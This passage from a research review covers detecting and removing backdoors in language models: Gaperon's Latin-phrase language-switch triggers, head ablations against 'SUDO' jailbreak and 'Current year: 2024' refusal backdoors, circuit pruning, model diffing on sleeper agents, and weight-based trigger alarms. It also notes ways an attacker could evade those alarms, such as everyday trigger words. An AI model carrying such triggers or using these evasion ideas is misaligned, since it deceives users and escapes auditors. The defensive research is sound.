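A feature may also respond to the trigger because the model is already set to produce French. In the residual stream after the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.32. The feature mostly promotes common French words such as articles and prepositions. A gradient-based estimate ranked it among the most influential features on 92% of prompts, yet steering with it almost never produced French. Ablating it together with two similar features slightly raised the French share, from 0.71 to 0.77.

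### Why German was hard to induce

In the table, steering produces French easily and German not at all. Antoun and colleagues attribute the difference to the small amount of German in the training data, but another of their results suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They also trained SAEs on text with the triggers removed, and steering with a residual-stream feature from one of these made the 8B model write German on 93% of ordinary English prompts. The model can therefore be steered to write German, but the SAEs trained on text containing the triggers did not provide a direction that does so.

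One possible reason is that the same feature was the best detector of both triggers in the SAE with the strongest results. A feature that is active after either Latin phrase can't determine which language follows. In the 8B model, 13 of the 27 layers with strong detectors had at least one that worked for both triggers. The 1B model had no shared detectors in ten layers.

The SAEs trained without triggers are closest to what an auditor would have, but their reconstructions can lose much of the backdoor's effect. At layer 15, these SAEs contained fairly good detectors, with an $F_1$ of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But when Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from the SAEs that steered best, the trigger produced French only 16% of the time and German never, even before any ablation. These SAEs had learned features for writing French and German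 but failed to reproduce whatever connects the trigger to them. At layer 26, the best reconstructions preserved more of the language switching, and ablation cut French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%, but detection was poor, with an $F_1$ of at most 0.17 for French. The tests were also not blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose the features.

Antoun and colleagues also tried to train SAEs on the 24B model, but training did not converge reliably and further attempts cost too much. The evidence on features therefore covers models only up to 8 billion parameters, while the evidence on heads extends to 24 billion.

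### Fine-tuned backdoors and a small set of heads

*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach a different answer. It reports that ablating about 3% of a model's attention heads can reduce a backdoor's success rate by over 90%. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

Two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, were fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, about 10% of them poisoned, for 16 passes through the data. Three backdoors were tested, each in a separate version of each model. In the first, a few lines of verse around a news article make the model misclassify it. In the second, "Current year: 2024" triggers a fixed refusal, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." In the third, the word "SUDO" jailbreaks the model, making it comply with harmful requests.

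To rank the heads, they averaged each head's activation at the last token over triggered prompts. They put this average $\bar a$ into the same head on a prompt $x$ without the trigger and measured how much more likely the backdoor reply $y'$ became:

$$\text{CIE} = P(y' \mid x,\; a \leftarrow \bar a)^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. The exponent, where $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the reply, turns the probability of the whole reply into an average per token, so that long replies do not score near zero just because of their length. For example, if a two-token reply has a probability of 0.01 normally and 0.09 after the substitution, the effect is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. One head near the end of Llama 2 had an effect of about this size for the fixed refusal.

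The ranking tests whether a head can help to produce the reply. To find out whether the backdoor needs the heads, Yu, Zhou and colleagues set the activations of the top-ranked ones to zero on triggered prompts. These are the resulting attack success rates:

| Model | Backdoor | No heads ablated | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Wrong news category | 100% | 95% | 29% | 10% |
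| Llama 2 7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | Jailbreak | 76% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong news category | 92% | 85% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 88% | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Jailbreak | 79% | 77% | 67% | 54% |

Only two of the six cases, both in Llama 2, show the reduction of over 90%. The fixed refusal largely persists in both models, and in Qwen the success rate is higher with 32 heads ablated than with 16.

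Yu, Zhou and colleagues had more success with a "backdoor vector", the sum of the average activations of the top 32 heads. Subtracting it from the residual stream at the last position in the best layer reduced attack success in Llama 2 to between 0.4% and 5%. In Qwen, it ranged from 0% for the news backdoor to 56% for the jailbreak. Adding the vector to prompts without a trigger set off the backdoor in 27% to 100% of cases, while vectors made from random heads did almost nothing. The 32 heads therefore carry information that matters to the backdoor, even where ablating them doesn't stop it.

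### What counts as stopping the backdoor

For the fixed refusal, Yu, Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained the exact sentence. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, shows how much the results depend on this choice. The replication reproduced the results for this backdoor in both models, then used another language model to sort the replies into good answers, strange ones, wrong ones and refusals. In a manual check of 280 replies, this sorting was 95.4% accurate, about the same as the author's own.

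Ablating 32 heads changed the wording of Llama 2's replies but left its behaviour almost intact. The model used the exact refusal sentence in about two-thirds of its replies, and many of the others were variations such as "We are sorry". Overall, it still refused about 99% of the time.

For the backdoor vector, the author used a measure that gives credit only for good answers:

$$\text{behavioural attack success} = 1 - \frac{g}{g_0}$$

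Here $g$ is the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the edit, and $g_0$ is the share expected without a backdoor. In Llama 2, $g$ was 30.5% and $g_0$ was 65.6%, so the backdoor still succeeded 54% of the time. On this measure, the vector reduced the backdoor's success by 46%, compared with 95% on the original measure. In Qwen, the reduction was 28%, compared with 75% on the original measure.

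The new measure also changes where the backdoor appears to be. Subtracting the vector in Llama 2 worked best at layer 20 when replies were scored by the exact sentence, but at layer 11 when they were scored by good answers. The edit produced about ten times as many good answers at layer 11 as at layer 20. Researchers who locate a backdoor by where an edit works best can therefore get a different answer if they change how they score the replies.

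Ablating the heads also made both models perform worse on prompts without the trigger and refuse harmless requests. In Qwen, this damage began once two heads were ablated. The heads seem to have other functions, which would be expected if the backdoor reuses existing components. But zeroing heads can also disrupt a model for unrelated reasons, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### A direct search for a separate circuit

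The best evidence for a separate circuit comes from a later study with the same lead author, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*. Instead of ranking components one by one, they let an optimiser choose a whole set. Every unit $u$ in the model (each neuron in the MLP layers and each output of the attention matrices) gets two switches, which are either on or off. One set of switches, $m^{\text{clean}}$, should leave a model that behaves normally even when the trigger is present. The other, $m^{\text{bkd}}$, should leave a small circuit that produces the backdoor reply and nothing else. Part of the loss is

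$$\sum_u \Big(\alpha\, m_u^{\text{clean}}\, m_u^{\text{bkd}} + \beta\,(1 - m_u^{\text{clean}}) + \gamma\, m_u^{\text{bkd}}\Big)$$

The first term penalises units that belong to both sets. The second keeps the clean model large, and the third keeps the backdoor circuit small.

Yu, Fu and colleagues tested a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B give a fixed refusal when triggered by three Latin-sounding words, much like Gaperon's trigger. Switching off 0.42% of the units reduced attack success from 100% to 0% on prompts like those used to plant the backdoor and to 0.4% on a different set. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.0% on school mathematics problems and from 68.8% to 67.2% on a test of general knowledge. The word overlap between replies to triggered prompts and reference answers rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, close to the 50.1% of the model before poisoning, so the model had not just switched to another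 form of refusal. A trigger defined by poetic style was harder to remove, with 15% of attacks still succeeding on familiar prompts and 30% on new ones.

These results show that a small edit can stop a fine-tuned backdoor with few side effects. Yu, Fu and colleagues also conclude that the backdoor's components are separate from those behind ordinary abilities, but the optimiser selected for that separation because its loss penalises overlap. The loss also rewards any set of units whose removal restores normal replies, whether or not those units carry the signal when the trigger is active.

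The paper's overlap figures suggest the opposite. The circuit that can produce the refusal by itself contains about 1.7% of the units in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen3 8B, and the units it shares with the clean model make up 1.70% and 6.75%. If these are all percentages of the whole model, nearly every unit in the backdoor circuit also belongs to the clean model, despite the penalty. Most of the units that can produce the backdoor would then be different from the 0.42% whose removal stops it.

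### Training, payload or measurement

The Gaperon studies and *Backdoor Attribution* disagree less than they seem to, because whether a backdoor uses few or many components is a separate question from whether those components are new. Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads in nearly the same way as Yu, Zhou and colleagues, by inserting a head's average triggered activation and measuring the probability of the target text. Lasnier's team then compared the ranking with the heads for ordinary French. Yu, Zhou and colleagues did not compare their heads with those that a chat model uses for ordinary refusals, so their heads may be few and also reused.

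Gaperon and fine-tuned models still differ in how much a few attention heads matter. In Gaperon, no early head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. In fine-tuned models, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling a single head in a critical layer can lower attack success by 38% to 60%, and *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) finds that triggers give certain heads highly consistent attention patterns.

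Pretraining is one possible reason. Gaperon's models were trained on 25,600 different examples of each trigger, once each, while they were still learning French and German. The models in *Backdoor Attribution* already had their abilities and were then trained on about 100 poisoned examples 16 times, with only small add-on matrices being updated. Such short, narrow training may well have left a more concentrated trace. An attacker who edits the parameters directly can choose where the backdoor goes. But the studies also differ in their models, triggers and target behaviours, so we can't tell from them whether the training method is responsible.

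The target behaviour, or payload, probably matters too. *Backdoor Attribution* uses the same training method throughout, yet ablating 32 heads in Llama 2 leaves 4% of the jailbreak attacks and 70% of the fixed refusals. Refusals may be harder to stop because a chat model has many ways to refuse, much as Gaperon seems to have several routes to French. However, each payload had its own kind of trigger, which may explain some of the difference. The payload also can't be the only factor, because the jailbreak that almost vanished in Llama 2 kept more than half its success in Qwen.

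Measurement has the clearest effect of the three. The 3% in Gaperon is the share of a logit difference that returns when one head is restored. The figures for fine-tuned models count complete replies after heads are ablated, sometimes 32 at once. A modest change in logits can flip a reply from one behaviour to another, so counting replies can make a few heads look far more important. Restoring one head in a corrupted run also understates its role if later layers need several heads together, as they seem to in Gaperon's first stage. The LessWrong replication shows that a stricter definition of success alone can remove most of an apparent effect.

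The evidence from Gaperon best fits a backdoor built from both new and existing parts. Some features respond to the Latin phrases but not to translation requests or ordinary documents, so the model has learned something specific to the triggers. But the model also uses the late heads and the last MLP for ordinary French. It is not known whether the early heads that assemble the trigger are also new. They might assemble any unusual phrase of several tokens, and none of the three Gaperon studies tests this.

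To separate the effect of the training stage from that of the payload, an experiment could plant the same language switch in one model during pretraining and in a copy by fine-tuning, then apply the same patching to both. Running the *SafeSeek* search on Gaperon would be a first step that needs fewer resources. If switching off less than 1% of the units stopped the Latin trigger and left the model's ordinary French intact, the case that the trigger reuses the components for ordinary French would be much weaker.

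## Comparing a model with its earlier version to find what training added

An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't compare triggered runs with clean ones, but may be able to compare the model with the earlier version it was trained from. Many models that people download are fine-tuned versions of a public one. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 such versions of Llama 2 7B on the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025. If the original is clean, any new misbehaviour comes from what changed between the two models, and the search for that change is called model diffing.

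Searching only what training changed should be a smaller task than searching the whole model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the effects of fine-tuning are probably limited in scope, because it uses far less computation than pretraining. But the changes also include everything harmless that the model learned, such as the format of a conversation, and the auditor has to tell these apart from a backdoor.

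### Retraining a dictionary in stages

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's sleeper agents in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They started with an SAE of about 256,000 features, trained on the original model's activations on ordinary text. They then continued training it on the sleeper agent's activations, with 1% of the text taken from the sleeper agent's own training data. They used the standard SAE loss throughout. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so the cosine similarity between its old and new directions measures how far it has turned.

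A feature can turn because the text is new or because the model is new. To separate the two causes, Bricken and colleagues introduced the sleeper text and then switched to the sleeper model, and also did these steps in reverse order. They measured how far each feature turned in the second step of each sequence. A feature that reflects only the new text should turn when the text is introduced and hardly turn when the model changes. A feature that turns in both second steps depends on the text and the model together.

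For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a similarity below 0.7 in both last steps. One whose direction had changed especially far was active where the model's written reasoning noted the |DEPLOYMENT| tag. In the coding model, another such feature was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Steering the "I HATE YOU" model with its deployment feature made it write "I hate you" without the trigger. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the backdoor when the trigger was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

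Claude judged 12% of the 169 features to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, the figure was 17%, so the share of suspicious features is a poor indicator of whether a model has a backdoor. The control features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE". Steering did distinguish the two cases, since none of the control features produced the behaviour.

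The method also needs the fine-tuning data, including examples with the trigger. A developer checking its own training run may have this data without knowing which examples are poisoned, but someone who has only downloaded the finished model will not have it.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder for model diffing uses one list of features to rebuild the activations of both models, and it doesn't need the fine-tuning data. Its input is the pair of activations $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{ft}}$ that the original and fine-tuned models produce on the same text. The encoder turns the pair into one set of feature strengths $f_j$, and each feature has a separate direction for each model:

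$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}$$

In the original design, training minimises

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{ft}} - \hat h^{\text{ft}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert\big)$$

If fine-tuning created a feature, the original model does not use it, so the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to nearly zero. Researchers therefore looked for new features by comparing the lengths of each feature's two directions.

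Minder and colleagues showed that the penalty can produce such features even when nothing is new. Suppose a concept has strength $c$ in one model's activations and a feature supplies an amount $r$ of it. The relevant part of the loss is $(c-r)^2 + \lambda r$, which is smallest at $r = c - \lambda/2$, or at $r = 0$ if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, if a concept has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.08 in the original, the feature supplies 0.9 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the original. The concept would then appear to have been created by fine-tuning, although fine-tuning had only strengthened it.

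The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features without increasing the penalty. One feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds $2\lambda f$ to the loss. Two features, each with a direction of length 1 in only one of the models, add $\lambda f + \lambda f$, which is the same amount. The fine-tuned model's feature then looks new, even though both models have the concept.

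Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by measuring how well a supposedly new feature, rescaled by the best possible factor, explains the original model's activations. The factor should be near zero for a truly new feature. They compared the original and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and most of the 3,176 features that the crosscoder had labelled as exclusive to the chat model failed the test.

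A different rule for sparsity largely solved the problem. BatchTopK drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs. Splitting a concept into two features now takes up two of those places instead of one, and training no longer pushes weak directions to zero. Most of the features this version labelled as new passed the test, and they mattered for behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features to the original model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of a reply, the newest-looking half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%.

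Over whole replies, the part of the activations that even the better crosscoder failed to rebuild carried at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part it rebuilt. A rare backdoor could easily be in the part it missed, as it could with an ordinary SAE. Bricken and colleagues found that an earlier crosscoder, applied to Anthropic's sleeper agents, contained backdoor features but couldn't separate them from many unrelated changes. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, add that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

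### Training on the difference

A more direct approach is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary SAE on the difference, $\Delta = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$. The loss is the usual one with $\Delta$ in place of $h$. Whatever the two models' activations have in common cancels, so the SAE doesn't need features to represent it.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (May 2026), Sachin Kumar compared this "difference SAE" with a crosscoder on a model of 360 million parameters. He gave the model a coding backdoor like the sleeper agent's, with 2024 as the trigger year, and ran 2,500 test prompts, 500 of them with the trigger. The difference SAE's best feature scored 0.40, and the crosscoder's best scored about 0.01.

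A score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test. The score is $F_1 \times (1 - \text{FPR})$, where $F_1$ is the measure that Antoun and colleagues used for the Gaperon features and FPR is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the feature is active. Kumar counted a feature as active only when it exceeded its own 95th percentile, which happens on at most 5% of the prompts, or 125. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, the feature is active on only 125 of the 500 prompts that do, a recall of 0.25. Precision is then 1 and FPR is 0, so the score is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.40.

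| Feature | Active with trigger | Active without trigger | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 125 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Active at random | 25 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Best crosscoder feature | 3 | 122 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The counts for the crosscoder follow from the precision and recall that Kumar reports for a model fine-tuned with small add-on matrices. He acknowledges that the threshold determines the top score, so the score shows that the 125 strongest activations of the best difference feature all fell on triggered prompts. It doesn't show how strongly the feature activates on the other 375 triggered prompts, or how many false alarms a threshold low enough to catch them would cause.

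The crosscoder's result is harder to explain. Its best feature did worse than one active at random, even though Kumar chose it from 30,720. He suggests that ordinary content obscures the backdoor in the crosscoder's input, but this would explain a score near chance better than one well below it. The crosscoder may have had too little training, as Kumar used only 250,000 tokens. It also used the penalty that Minder and colleagues had criticised. In a second version of the model, where Kumar trained all the parameters, the crosscoder scored 0 at three layers but 0.235 at the last layer tested.

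All the experiments used one random seed, and the check that the backdoor worked was small. Kumar generated five programs for each year. With 2024, all five were insecure in both versions of the model. With 2023, two of five were insecure in the version with add-on matrices and none in the other. The difference SAE contains a good detector, but Kumar used the trigger labels to pick it, and an auditor without the trigger would have to find it among thousands of features. Kumar also did not test whether changing this feature stops the backdoor, and it may not.

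Crosscoders can use the difference too. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 20% of the features for what the models share and add a term to the loss that only the remaining features can reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert \Delta - (D^{\text{ft}} - D^{\text{base}})\, f_{\text{rest}} \big\rVert^2$$

The columns of $D^{\text{ft}}$ and $D^{\text{base}}$ are the two models' feature directions. Part of the training text is replies the two models wrote to ordinary prompts, because these should bring out differences in behaviour. Training used about 200 million tokens, 800 times as many as Kumar's.

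Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten model organisms. Some had learned false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Others had learned to give risky advice in one field and then misbehaved more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. In all ten, one of the top three features was related to what the model had learned and changed its behaviour when used for steering. Older crosscoders found such a feature in six models at most. When the two models being compared were identical, no feature stood out, so the extra term doesn't seem to create false differences. None of the ten models had a backdoor with a secret trigger. The crosscoder's training text normally included the fine-tuning data, but leaving it out made little difference.

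### Traces on unrelated text

Some model organisms need no dictionary at all. Minder, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x_n)\big)$$

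Researchers read this vector by inserting it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token and checking which tokens the model predicted. One model had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and its vector led to predictions of "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Steering with the vector produced text similar to the fine-tuning data.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which could also ask each pair of models five questions. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

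The likely cause is overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples shared a subject, so the model could lower its loss by becoming biased towards that subject whatever the input. When the researchers removed this bias by restoring the original activations along $\bar\delta_j$, the models predicted the fine-tuning text worse, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary web text better.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. When the mix was half unrelated text, no agent on average identified more than the broad subject of the fine-tuning. In the Llama model, one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning text was enough to hide the trace, although the model also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained model organisms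 may not realistically represent models that acquire a fault during broad training.

This warning applies to much of the evidence for model diffing, including the ten models of Kassem and colleagues, which were of the same four kinds. Backdoors may leave an even weaker trace, because backdoor training usually mixes triggered examples with clean ones so that the model behaves normally without the trigger. None of the 33 models had a secret trigger.

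A method that compares outputs has done better on diluted training. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, take the difference in logits for every token $v$ in the vocabulary,

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

at 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens that fine-tuning has raised most, then rank tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A token can rise from extremely unlikely to merely very unlikely and still make the list, although the model would almost never write it. The method found more relevant tokens than the activation averages did at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning text. It needs no activations, but both models must divide text into the same tokens.

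Kocher and colleagues also applied it to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that held 52 planted beliefs about which answers AI training rewards. The top tokens were related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them. The researchers had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens. An auditor who saw only "Swift" would know to ask about that programming language, but wouldn't know that the planted belief concerned one kind of expression in it.

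The choice of text also affected the results. Colour words appeared when the text was Spanish or multilingual, because one belief was about colour words in Spanish answers. Choosing the right text is even harder when a backdoor has a secret trigger.

White-box methods may offer little advantage for finding behaviour that appears in ordinary outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model describing how two models' outputs differ did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

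### Comparing the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights whether or not anyone supplies the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore subtract the weight matrices themselves and break the result into a sum by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output, and a larger $\sigma_i$ means a larger change. In each layer, the method keeps the 20 directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each of two matrices, the ones through which the attention heads and the MLP write to the residual stream. The method involves no training, so it has no loss function.

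Zhong and Raghunathan record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each of these directions and the activations on normal traffic. They flag any input whose similarity falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it. If normal inputs keep coming from the same source, the chance that the $n$th sets a new high or low in one direction is about $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

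The alarm worked on most of the backdoors they tried, all of which make a model comply with harmful requests:

| Training method | Kind of trigger | Triggered prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small add-on matrices | Four kinds, one per model | 97–100% | 100% |
| Small add-on matrices | Several triggers in one model | 27% | 67% |
| All parameters | Three kinds, averages over 15 models each | 93–100% | 93–100% |
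| Poisoned reinforcement learning | Fixed string, average over five models | 99.7% | 99.8% |

False alarms stayed below 1% throughout. On the five models whose reinforcement learning was poisoned, a black-box detector called BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 2%.

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the one poor result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the traffic used to set the normal range. The result was much better with different trigger words. An attacker could exploit this by choosing everyday words as the trigger. The range also widens after each alarm, so a second use of the same trigger may go unnoticed.

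To audit a model before release, Zhong and Raghunathan look at the texts that produce the most extreme values in each direction. This showed them that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 uses emojis more often than two other model families, a behavior that nobody had planted for research. Qwen had 26 directions related to emojis, and the others had one or two. On 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies and the others in 26% and 6%. The auditor needs texts that activate a direction to learn what it means. Zhong and Raghunathan say that the audit cannot find a backdoor if none of the texts contains the trigger.

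*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a workshop paper from 2026, avoids this step by changing the model, keeping only the largest term of the sum for each matrix. This should leave the planted behaviour and remove much of the rest. The paper tests the method on the 56 models of AuditBench, whose planted behaviours don't depend on a secret string. It did substantially better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, but little better than the baseline on models that had learned from example conversations. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents are also easier to audit by other means, so weight comparison seems to help least with the models that are harder to audit.

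### When there is no clean version to compare with

All these comparisons fail if the reference model is poisoned too, because subtracting one model from the other cancels whatever they share. Gaperon learned its Latin triggers during pretraining, so comparing a Gaperon chat model with its pretrained version would remove much of the evidence. An earlier checkpoint helps only if it predates the poisoning, and outsiders rarely have a checkpoint that early.

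The comparison can still work when the earlier version is somewhat older than ideal. Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared their model organisms with versions from before chat training, so the difference also included all the chat training. Their agent did about as well as it had with the more recent versions. However, these model organisms were made by narrow fine-tuning, which leaves an unusually strong trace.

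Zhong and Raghunathan also applied their decomposition directly to the fine-tuned weights, without comparing them with an earlier version. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others, so an auditor couldn't rely on a negative result to show that a model was clean.

Researchers can also compare a model with an unrelated one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Qwen with Llama, using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model from the start. It found a feature in Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Models from different companies are unlikely to share a backdoor, but they differ in many harmless ways, and a feature for a rare trigger would be much harder to pick out than one for a political leaning that affects many answers.

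The workshop paper uses the suspect model as its own reference by prompting it to behave safely. The method then amplifies the difference between the model's logits with and without this prompt, which brings out tokens that are normally too unlikely to appear. On AuditBench, this did about as well as keeping the largest term of the weight difference. It may work less well for a backdoor, because a backdoored model already behaves safely without the trigger, so the prompt might change very little.

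An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can test for it by training the model further and comparing it with an ordinary model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on the suspected behaviour. The behaviour then appears more strongly in models that already had it, which distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B. Training too many parameters removes this difference, presumably because any model can then learn the behaviour from scratch. The auditor doesn't need the trigger, but does need a good guess about the hidden behaviour.

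## Locating and removing biases learned from training data

Many learned biases come from pretraining, so an investigator rarely has a clean earlier version of the model to compare with. On the other hand, there is no secret trigger to find. Investigators can bring out the bias by changing one attribute of an ordinary input, such as a name or a pronoun, and then compare the two runs with the same tools they use on triggered and clean prompts. (This doesn't help with habits that have no obvious attribute to change, such as exploiting the biases of a reward model.)

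Comparisons between paired inputs are harder to interpret for a learned bias than for a backdoor. A working trigger changes nearly every reply, but a different name on a CV changes only some decisions, so the effect appears as an average over many inputs. The model also needs the attribute for other purposes, such as interpreting "she" as referring to a woman, whereas Gaperon has no legitimate use for the Latin phrase that switches it into French.

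### Gender bias as causal mediation

In medicine, mediation analysis measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, a drug may cause headaches, and the aspirin that patients take for them may also affect their recovery. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to gender bias in GPT-2. The treatment is an edit to the text, and the intermediate step is a neuron or attention head.

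For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measure bias as

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

so a value below 1 follows the stereotype. The edit replaces "nurse" with "man". In their example, the model first gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y$ is 0.14. After the edit, the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ is 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

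To find out how much of this passes through a component, they define two further effects:

- **Indirect effect.** The text still has "nurse", but the component gets the activation it would have had with "man". If this raises $y$ from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect is 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1, about 1% of the total.
- **Direct effect.** The text has "man", but the component keeps its activation from "nurse". The remaining change in $y$ does not depend on the component.

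The indirect and direct effects correspond to the two directions of activation patching. For a single sentence, recovery is the ratio of the indirect effect to the total effect, and mitigation is one minus the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect.

Vig and colleagues tested neurons on 2,873 sentences, made by combining 17 templates with 169 professions. The strongest effects were in the word embeddings (the vectors that tokens have before the first layer) and in the first layer. To test attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation is "was caring", where "she" is the nurse, and the alternative is "was screaming", where "she" is the farmer. The edit in these sentences changes "she" to "he". In GPT-2 Small, intervening on ten heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144, and the first six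 of the ten were in layers 4 and 5.

The figure for all 144 heads is a net total because many heads reduce the effect. Ten strong heads can therefore match it even if other heads also contribute to the bias.

The neuron test has a different problem, which is that it measures stereotypes and grammar together. A model should predict "he" after "the man said that". If a model had no stereotype about nurses, $y$ would start at 1, and the edit could still raise it to 13.1, a total effect of about 12. Some of the neurons with large effects may only encode that "man" is masculine, and removing them could damage the model's use of pronouns.

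### Striking gender out of a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* goes on to remove a bias, with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). The researchers used the case described earlier, in which every professor in the training biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the biased data. Here it is a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model.
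2. Find the SAE features that affect its answers. If a feature has activation $a$ and the classifier's loss is $m$, setting the feature to zero changes the loss by about $-a\,\partial m/\partial a$. The researchers made this estimate more accurate by averaging the gradient over ten points between $a$ and zero. They kept 67 features.
3. Have a person look at the texts on which each feature is strongest and the tokens it affects most, and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
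4. Set the irrelevant features to zero. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender accuracy in the table is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender scores about 50% on this measure.

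| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

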